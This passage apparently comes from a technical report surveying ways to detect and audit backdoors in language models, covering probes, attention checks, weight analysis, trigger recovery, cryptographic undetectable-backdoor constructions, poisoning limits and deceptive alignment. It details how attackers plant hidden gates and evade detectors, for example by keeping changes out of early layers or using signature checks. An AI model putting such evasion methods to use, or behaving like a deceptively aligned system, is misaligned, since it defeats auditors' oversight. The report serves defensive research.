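An auditor could add examples of the specialist behavior to the trusted set to stop the method from flagging it, but a few examples might not be enough. In a test on images, the AUROC fell only from 98.4 to 93.1 percent when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger. If language models behave similarly, the method would still flag the specialist behavior when examples of it made up 5 percent of the trusted set.

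The method also takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, while the activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and theirs for confirmation. Like a probe, their method can recognize a triggered input when one arrives but does not search for the trigger.

### Detecting text that a model ignores

Output checks are least useful when a backdoor makes a model omit something. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) tested several detectors on models that ignore any text between two markers. The strongest version of the backdoor was trained into six models with 4 to 120 billion parameters.

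Without the markers, an auditor would see nothing unusual in the models' outputs. An auditor who knows the markers can put a fact between them and ask about it. The unmodified models answered all eight such questions, and the backdoored ones answered none.

**Final-layer probes.** Russinovich trained probes to identify the ignored text from the hidden state just before the answer. The probes succeeded 79 and 57 percent of the time on two weaker versions of the backdoor, so those models still represented the text even though their outputs denied seeing it. On the strongest version, the probes succeeded only 2.2 to 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

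Probes at every layer of the strongest version detected a faint trace remaining in the early layers. The best probe succeeded about 7 percent of the time on one small model and about 21 percent on another.

**Attention.** The strongest version was trained with a penalty on attention to the marked text, which hid the text from probes but made attention to it unusually low. Russinovich divided later tokens' attention to the marked text by their attention to an equally long passage just before it. The ratio was 0.76 to 1.97 in the unmodified models and 0.0002 to 0.43 in the backdoored ones. Without the penalty, one model's ratio was almost normal, but probes could identify the ignored text every time.

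An auditor who doesn't know the markers can measure this ratio for each pair in a list of candidates. The real pair ranked first of 192 in every backdoored model tested. Searches without a list never found the real pair, because guesses that didn't resemble the markers hardly changed the ratio.

Russinovich also trained a backdoor to keep the attention ratio normal. On one model the ratio was 1.20, but the model could retrieve 97 percent of the facts it was supposed to ignore. On another, the ratio was 1.04 and the model retrieved 71 percent of them, so the backdoor partly survived. The experiments do not establish whether a better attack could defeat both probes and attention checks.

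A legitimate version of this behavior would trigger the same alarm. Russinovich built an openly declared safeguard that prevents all tokens outside the markers from attending to the text between them. This could, for instance, keep confidential material out of an answer. The safeguard's attention ratio is exactly 0, lower than that of any backdoored model.

Replacing the marked text with random tokens can separate the two. When Russinovich did this, the safeguarded models' next-token scores did not change, while the scores of the three backdoored models tested this way changed slightly on all 40 documents. The auditor can therefore check the safeguard's declared property directly, instead of treating low attention as evidence of misbehavior.

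### From an alarm to an explanation

After detecting hidden behavior, an auditor still has to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers with a recognizable meaning, such as a particular year, when the auditor already knows the payload. They searched for changes to the hidden state that would produce the payload, then used the model's interpretable features to work out what those changes represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, similarly reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

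Even a correct explanation may point to a legitimate modification. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had edited to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some appeared to work through mechanisms resembling backdoors. A detector could reasonably flag such an edit even though it was made for safety. The alarm would also be justified if the developer had said the knowledge was gone.

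## Reading weights for conditional behavior

Unlike activations, the weights are the same for every input, so an auditor can look for a backdoor in them without guessing the trigger. To recognize a backdoor among millions or billions of weights, the auditor needs something to compare the weights with.

### What a weight audit compares

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect's:

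**ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)**

A LoRA adapter's file already contains this difference, BA. It includes everything that fine-tuning changed, so the declared task and any hidden behavior are mixed together. Knowing which weights changed may not help separate them, since Mendoza-Smith's repair with a hidden marker was confined to the same weights as the honest repair.

Other fine-tuned versions of the same base model can show what ordinary training changes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on it. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Most of the ranking comes from the base model, so a token's high rank is weak evidence of a backdoor.

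An auditor who lacks the base model can compare parts of the suspect model with one another. For example, the final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the model classify every kind of image as "speed limit", the row for that class often has an unusually large sum. Reese and colleagues describe a research team that looked for such outliers with a standard statistical test. An auditor can also collect many clean and backdoored models and train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights.

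### The record of the TrojAI program

TrojAI, the US intelligence research program on backdoors, tested these ideas in a series of competitions. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. According to Reese and colleagues, two main approaches emerged. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available. Trigger inversion, the reconstruction of triggers described earlier, needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful, especially as models grew.

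One team trained a linear classifier on model weights, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. The table shows the classifier's AUROC in six rounds.

| Round and task | With reference | Without reference | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| 11, image recognition | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 13, object detection | 52% | 55% | 93% |
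| 14, reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15, question answering | 97% | 90% | 99% |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 89% | 89% | 100% |

The reference model helped in three rounds and made no difference in two. In round 13, the classifier did little better than guessing with or without it. Round 10 used two model designs and a single dataset, which suits a classifier that learns from examples. Round 13 varied both. A different weight-based detector reached 75 percent in round 13, and a trigger-inversion method came first with 93 percent.

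The accuracy of weight classifiers also depends on how the models were trained. In a model trained from random starting weights, the hidden units can end up in any order, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th weight in another. On small digit-recognition models of this kind, sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 54 to 87 percent. But on one set of fine-tuned image models, whose units were still in the order of the shared starting model, sorting lowered the AUROC from 100 to 80 percent because it discarded useful information about position. An auditor therefore has to know something about a model's training to choose the right comparison.

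Backdoors were also harder to detect in larger models when the dataset and trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, whereas a small one needs larger, more visible changes. They add that other factors could contribute, since the classifier has more features to learn from in larger models and so needs more training examples.

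BAIT, which won the program's language-model competition, runs the model and searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether a highly predictable sentence follows. It had a perfect AUROC in the competition, but it would have no such sentence to find if the payload had no fixed wording.

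### Classifying LoRA adapters by their weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier for adapters. Their idea was that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate an adapter's changes in few directions. The singular values of BA measure the strength of the change in each independent direction. Suppose two adapters of rank 4 have these singular values:

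| | Singular values | Share of the largest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out change | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Concentrated change | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the total is divided. The classifier uses both measures, along with the largest singular value, the overall size of the change and a measure of how extreme the largest entries in the change are. It calculates all five for each of four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter.

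The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier labeled all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters correctly. With only 50 clean adapters in each test, a false-positive rate of up to about 6 percent is still plausible.

The backdoored test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would detect other kinds of backdoor. The auditor also needs a new labeled collection for each model family, because the families differ from one another more than clean adapters differ from backdoored ones. The choice of layer also matters, since clean and backdoored adapters were 0.79 apart at layer 21 and 0.07 apart at layer 9 on a combined measure from 0 to 1.

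Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know could try to spread the change over more directions. The researchers expect this to weaken the backdoor but did not test it. Larger models may be harder to check even without such an attacker. Khilar cites a weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 100 percent on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65 percent on models with 7 billion.

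### Recovering a word of the trigger

A classifier's alarm gives the auditor nothing to try on the model. Khilar's method returns one token that should belong to the trigger. It never runs the suspect, but it does run the trusted base model, and it needs a clean fine-tune as a reference and five more to show what is normal:

1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's.
2. Use the base model to find the hidden state that each token typically produces at each early layer. Multiply it by the weight change there. The size of the result is the token's raw score.
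3. Calculate the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and find each token's mean and standard deviation.
4. Subtract the mean from the suspect's raw score and divide by the standard deviation. Report the word-like token with the highest result at any of the layers.

Suppose two tokens have these scores:

| Token | Raw score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
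| "the" | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

Of the fine-tuned models, only the suspect acts strongly on "ledger", while all of them act strongly on "the", which has the highest raw score. In an ablation on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token for all three with standardized scores and for none with raw scores.

Khilar planted backdoors that made small models agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model designs. The training data also contained similar phrases that did not change the model's behavior, such as "Safety ledger:", so a method that detected any repeated prefix could have returned the wrong word.

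Khilar then built attackers who try to avoid the method, some of whom know exactly what it calculates.

| What the attacker does | Trigger token found | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 | |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Keeps the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and adds noise to them | 0 of 8 | None |
| The same, with changes copied from a clean fine-tune instead of noise | 0 of 8 | Destroyed in 4 of 8 |
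| Penalizes the trigger's raw score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

The last attack is the most serious because it has no downside for the attacker, although it covers only two triggers. It still left evidence in all eight models, where a trigger token ranked first in at least one layer, but another token scored higher in a different layer. An auditor could examine the top token from every layer, about ten in all, but Khilar has not measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

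The same scores can also be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector missed no backdoors. This correction is important because an outside auditor may not know the learning rate, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

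In a test of six triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts reduced the attack's average success rate from 100 to 5 percent. However, the method does not locate the backdoor's mechanism. After every weight the method had read was reset to its original value, the attack still worked 97 percent of the time. All of these results come from models with at most half a billion parameters and one artificial task.

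### A language model that reviews the changes

An auditor also has to compare what an update does with what its maker declared. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on this task. Astra received a short brief describing what an update should change, six example tasks and a one-page summary of the weight changes. It then estimated the probability that the update had a security-relevant effect that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50 percent as a flag.

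A fixed script writes the summary, listing the tokens most closely aligned with the main directions in which the update changed each layer. It also feeds single tokens through part of the last layer, before and after the update, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. In Bulut's main backdoor, a secret project name makes the model write code that contacts "billing.northwind.invalid" instead of "billing.northwind.test". In one row of the summary, the update favors "invalid" where the model is about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had this effect. The summary can show the payload this way, but not the trigger.

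Bulut compared this with a summary of the model's outputs. To produce the summary, the original and updated models each read the six example tasks and their correct answers, and a script lists the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely.

| Updates to Gemma 3 270M | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
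| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The 80 clean updates in the second row share training settings with the backdoored ones. On a larger set of 320 clean updates, each with its own data, Astra flagged 7 (2.2 percent) from the weights. It described the backdoor correctly in all 40 cases it caught. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed the backdoor, Astra flagged none of the 47.

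The results for adapters depended heavily on the summary. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table about the last layer was empty. "Invalid" appeared on only 7 of the 48 pages, and Astra flagged none of them. Astra had also failed with raw adapter weights in Goworek and colleagues' test. Adapter weights can still contain evidence, since the classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found some after training on labeled examples.

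The output comparison worked although none of the example tasks contained the trigger. Without it, the backdoored models almost always wrote the correct address, but "invalid" had become a more likely alternative, so the implicit gate evidently did not fully suppress the backdoor behavior. Auditors should compare token probabilities when possible, even if they have no trigger to try, because this check took only 12 runs of the models.

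Bulut had designed the weight summary around this kind of backdoor, and it worked less well on other kinds. Astra flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of an address. It flagged 2 of 16 updates with two further harmful behaviors that a different language model had proposed.

A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47 main backdoors, with 26 false alarms on the 320 clean updates. Much of the method's success in detecting backdoors therefore comes from the summary, and Astra's main advantage was fewer false alarms. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might keep the payload off the page, or use the weights to place misleading text there for the reviewer to read.

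### Microsoft's detector for edited neurons

The two previous methods need the base model, which an auditor may not have. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works without it. The detector looks for edits that rewrite a few rarely active neurons so that a trigger makes the model output an attacker's command.

Two AI agents first audited 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Each agent saw one checkpoint at a time and could inspect and run it for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of the edited checkpoints and one unedited one, but gave no verdict on the other 102 unedited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent of the edited checkpoints and two unedited ones, and wrongly declared 41 percent of the edited ones clean.

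An automatic detector is much quicker. Zeng and colleagues took two measurements from the agents' approach, both of which look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for their layer. They derived three more from the way the edits are made. A classifier trained on 151 of the checkpoints gave these results on the other 66:

| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
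|---|---|---|
| Two from the agents' approach | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from the design of the edits | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The low false-positive rate depends on knowing how the attacker makes the edits. The detector may also do worse on new models than it did in these tests. All 114 edited checkpoints are variants of three base models, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so the training set probably included close relatives of the test checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on this family of edits, so it is unknown how well it would work against an attacker who changed the design to avoid it.

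If the base model is available, one recommended check is to compare the suspect model's weights with the base model's. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while these edits change a few neurons a lot.

### When few checkpoints are edited

Suppose a public model hub has 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them contain such edits. If the detector performed as it did in the test, its results would be:

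| | Edited | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints on the hub | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 91 | 9,690 |
| Flagged again by Opus 5.5 | 51 | 188 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the detector's 9,781 flags would be correct. The detector flagged three of only 31 clean checkpoints in the test, so its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2 to 26 percent. Even at 2 percent, about 96 percent of the flags would be false.

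The detector could still be useful for choosing which checkpoints to audit. The last row assumes that Opus 5.5 audits every flagged checkpoint and that its errors are independent of the detector's. About one in five of the checkpoints still flagged after the audits would then be edited. But the hub would have to pay for 9,781 audits of up to two hours each, and the two steps together would miss 49 of the 100 edited checkpoints. The errors might also not be independent, because a clean model with unusual neurons could cause false positives in both steps.

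Half of the detector's flags would be correct only if its false-positive rate were about 0.09 percent. Showing a rate that low would take about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm, by the 3/n rule from the discussion of behavioral tests. None of the four studies tested nearly that many.

### Harmless gates in the clean sets

A low false-positive rate would be evidence that a detector can distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate gate only if the clean models the researchers tested contained legitimate gates.

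| Study | Clean models | Harmless hidden rules tested |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and answering questions | None |
| Khilar | Fine-tunes that learned only correct answers | None |
| Bulut | Fine-tunes for writing code | 16 updates |
| Zeng and colleagues | Public models, including instruction-tuned and distilled ones | None added |

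The first two methods would probably flag some legitimate gates. The style backdoors in *Backdoor4Good* are LoRA adapters that give a fixed greeting when a marker is present, so they might have the same concentrated weight changes as a harmful adapter. Khilar's method might also return part of the invocation sequence for an adapter that the developer had declared. That result would be correct, and the auditor could check the recovered token against the declaration.

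Bulut's 16 harmless updates used a secret phrase to rename a variable or add a line to a web request. Astra flagged none of them, although signs of the rule appeared on 12 of the 16 pages. With so small a sample, the true rate of flagging such updates could still be as high as 21 percent. Astra passed them because Bulut had asked it to flag only changes relevant to security. But the brief said that the update should change nothing else, so these rules were outside its declared scope and would count as covert under this report's working test.

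A stronger test kept the weights the same and changed what the brief allowed. When the brief allowed requests to go to ".invalid" addresses, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates. When the brief instead allowed a redirect to a different domain, Astra flagged 42. In a small trial on a 1-billion-parameter model, Astra still flagged two of nine updates whose redirect the brief allowed, because it also reported other changes to web addresses.

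## What theory says about detecting hidden gates

Most of the detectors described so far catch some backdoors and miss others, and better ones might catch more. But if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, someone who builds a model's weights can include a gate that no practical detector will find. How far this limit on detection applies depends on how the gate got into the model and what the auditor is trying to do.

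### Two kinds of undetectable backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability by comparison with honest training. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers a backdoored model and keeps a secret key. For any application, the company can use the key to find a small change, such as to the last few digits of the loan amount, that reverses the decision.

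Suppose an auditor receives a model that is equally likely to come from the honest procedure or the dishonest one. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can identify the procedure noticeably more often than by guessing. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of the key. Its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. An attacker can therefore counter an auditor's extra computing power by using a longer key, although an auditor with unlimited time could still try every possibility.

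A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor with black-box access can detect it, and white-box undetectable if even efficient auditors who have the weights cannot detect it.

### A digital signature as the gate

Even a simple gate can be almost impossible to open by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a gate that divides the numbers in an input into groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. It opens only if the results match a secret pattern. With 40 groups, a random pattern has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of matching a given input, so it would take about 3.3 trillion random tests to rule out such a gate. The attacker can open it by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But the model has to store the pattern, so anyone with the weights could read it and use the backdoor too.

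A digital signature solves this problem for the attacker. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key can recognize a valid signature but cannot produce one. The attacker puts the public key in the model, which then treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature:

**f(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid, and base(x) otherwise**

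This is a hard gate whose value is the result of the signature check. The attacker opens it by writing the desired answer into the message and signing it with the private key.

The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A flaw in one signature scheme would expose gates built with it, but attackers could switch to another. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an auditor who only queries the model cannot distinguish it from the original. Even an auditor with the weights cannot find any input on which the two models differ, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

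However, the proof does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights. They might find the check even if they could not open the gate or learn what it does. An undeclared signature check would be reason enough to reject the model.

Further training may not remove the gate. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. The new network has one more layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect. But a network that never changed during fine-tuning would itself be suspicious.

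### Hiding the gate from someone who has the weights

The 2022 paper also describes white-box undetectable backdoors, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one kind, called random Fourier features, the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the output weights. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset to get t, and computes cos(2πt).

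The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input moves every unit's t by about one half, apart from whole numbers, which don't affect the cosine. Since

**cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)**

every hidden unit changes sign, and so does the model's answer. The company can use exactly the training data and algorithm that the client asked for, because it tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also protect encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

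This gate is easier to copy than the signature check, because anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. A client could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them, though such proofs take much more work than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since developers of ordinary neural networks also train the random starting weights. Whether such a gate could survive that training is an open question.

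*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Because a backdoored network and a clean one do not behave identically, the proof also needs one-way functions.

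| Gate | Models covered | Access that does not help the auditor | Assumption | Can an observer copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Queries | One-way functions | No |
| Altered random weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Weights | Hard lattice problems for one kind, finding a planted pattern in random data for the other | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | Any neural network, if honest developers obfuscate too | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | No |

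For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide a signal in ordinary-looking text, because words have no low-order digits to alter. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. An auditor can counter this attack by refusing obfuscated models. The guarantee covers only the comparison between a backdoored obfuscated model and a clean obfuscated one, so it does not apply if the developer has to hand over the network in its original form.

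Researchers proved in October 2026 that, under cryptographic assumptions, any capability of a model can be hidden behind a secret key so that even auditors with the model's weights cannot elicit it, as Schneier (2026) reports in *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models*.

### Whether poisoned data can produce such a gate

The attackers in these theorems control the weights or the random numbers behind them. Many real attackers can only slip examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that they cannot get the same protection:

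1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, labels a set of inputs with it and trains a model on them.
2. If the attack works, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so it has learned the rule from the labels.
3. An auditor with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the auditor fails, but so does the attacker.

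A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels, and an auditor can read any key that is part of the input.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 percent.

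| Rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Auditor's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90% to 94% | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82% to 87% | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorized many of the training examples without generalizing to new ones. An attacker who needed only a few triggers could still use the memorized examples. The argument therefore rules out a gate that accepts endless new triggers but that nobody else can learn. It does not rule out a backdoor with a single secret phrase.

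Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. The attacker's accuracy was 79 to 90 percent and the auditor's was 80 to 88.

The main condition is that the auditor already has a representative set of triggers. In the experiment with number lists, half of all possible inputs were triggers, whereas an auditor looking for a one-in-a-million trigger may have none. Kaneko treats finding examples as a separate problem and tests it only for triggers made of several strings that must all be present. The auditor used a trigger-reconstruction method to propose likely triggers, then checked how the model responded. This method relied on knowing the payload. For one or two strings, the approach worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten,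 most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs to carry information about the key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength this way. All known cryptographic backdoors involve direct control of the model or its random numbers.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who cannot find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognize it when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which the defender has the complete model:

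1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean model.
2. A random input from that source becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and differs from the clean model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

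The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose the clean model before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same. Suppose every available model outputs "yes" on exactly one input. The attacker could pick a clean model that outputs "yes" on the trigger, then create the backdoored model by moving the "yes" to another input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a model that outputs "no" on the input being checked.

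If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win by training many new models on small random samples labeled by the suspect model. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000. A sample of 200 inputs then has an 82 percent chance of containing no changed answers, so most of the new models learn only from clean labels. The defender runs the new models on the input in question and flags it if most of their answers differ from the suspect model's.

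This works only if 200 examples are enough to learn the task. The number needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of winning approaches 100% only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

With limited computing time, the defense still works for every class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Some classes that are hard to learn can also be defended. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for all logic circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can represent any such circuit, so no efficient defense works for all networks.

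For some models, the defender can examine how the suspect reached its answer instead of training anything. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer stored at the leaf the input reaches. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 30 tests deep receives about one input in a billion. A clean tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends less than one input in a million to leaves that deep.

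Suppose a backdoored tree differs from the clean one on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If both leaves were fewer than 30 questions deep, the trees would disagree on more than one input in 2⁶⁰. So at least one leaf is 30 or more questions deep, and it is almost certainly the one in the backdoored tree, because a random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the clean tree. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions on its path through the backdoored tree.

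Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, and they give an example of how one can fail. In their example, a logical formula has a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input, the trigger. Every operation in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a search for a part that behaves unusually on the trigger would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. A detector that looks for rarely active neurons could have the same weakness.

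### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this by working out the answer to one input from the model's answers to other inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is always 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model output 100 when x is 5. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 2, gets 3 and 5, and extends the straight line through these points to x = 5, which gives 11. The planted answer has no effect because the defender never queries the model at x = 5. In practice, the defender repeats this with many random pairs of points and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has changed some of those answers too.

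With more input variables, the defender picks two points on a line through the input in question. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so an attacker cannot predict where to plant wrong answers. The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables. But it magnifies small errors. With 100 variables, the suspect model's answers to most inputs have to be accurate to within 1/2,000 to guarantee that the method's answer is within 1 of the correct one.

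This avoids a weakness in an earlier defense from the 2022 paper. That defense averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, and an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can defeat it by using a bigger trigger or planting wrong answers at all the nearby inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. All of these methods assume that the inputs are spread uniformly over the possible range and that the correct answers closely follow a known type of rule. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small random sample. The methods don't require the model's weights or, unlike deleting a module, knowledge of where the unwanted behavior is.

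No such method can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender can't work out the answer to one input from the answers to others, and cleaning the model takes as much data as training a new one. It is not known whether common real-world data have a suitable pattern. For a chatbot, the defender would need to work out the right response to one prompt from the responses to randomly chosen prompts, and none of these methods provides a way to do that.

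### Gates that arise in ordinary training

None of these theorems directly covers a gate that nobody planted, as in conditional misalignment. Christiano and colleagues are interested in one such possibility, deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a less formal sense, which could still keep an auditor from finding the gate.

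Their positive results do not easily apply to ordinary training either. In the game, the trigger is random, but in ordinary training the data and the model's design determine which inputs open the gate. Training new models to check the suspect model is also less convincing when a similar process produced the problem, because the new models might learn the same behavior.

An auditor of an ordinary model may have access to the training data and the history of the training run, which might expose a gate that the auditor could not find from the finished weights. Similarly, in Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated construction, a defender who had the original key used to build the backdoored model could easily find the trigger.

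## Auditing a gate that has been declared

An auditor who knows where a gate is can read its value, set it by hand and compare the results on the same input. This greatly reduces the number of places where a hidden trigger could be, but doesn't rule one out.

Suppose a company sells a medical adapter for an open model and publishes the checkable declaration described earlier. The gate should open, with a score above 0.5, only on questions about human medicine, and the next-token probabilities should equal the base model's whenever it is shut. An auditor who has all the files can check this in six steps:

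1. Verify the base model.
2. Record where the gate opens.
3. Force the gate closed and compare the system with the base model.
4. Force the gate open.
5. Test near misses.
6. Search for a second condition among the inputs that open the gate.

The six steps come from separate studies, none of which applied all six to one model or tested whether the sequence can tell benign gates from malicious ones. The closest work is by Russinovich, who compared a declared safeguard with a backdoor, and Bulut, who compared harmless hidden rules with harmful ones.

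Most of the measurements below come from two studies of gated memory that looks up stored values for short phrases. Hou and Wang trained one of their memory tables on 1,000 medical exam questions, so it is a real counterpart to the medical adapter. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) put backdoors into the same general kind of memory.

### Verify the base

The auditor first checks that the base model is the one named in the declaration, usually by using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor computes a hash for every file and compares it with the value the model's publisher has signed.

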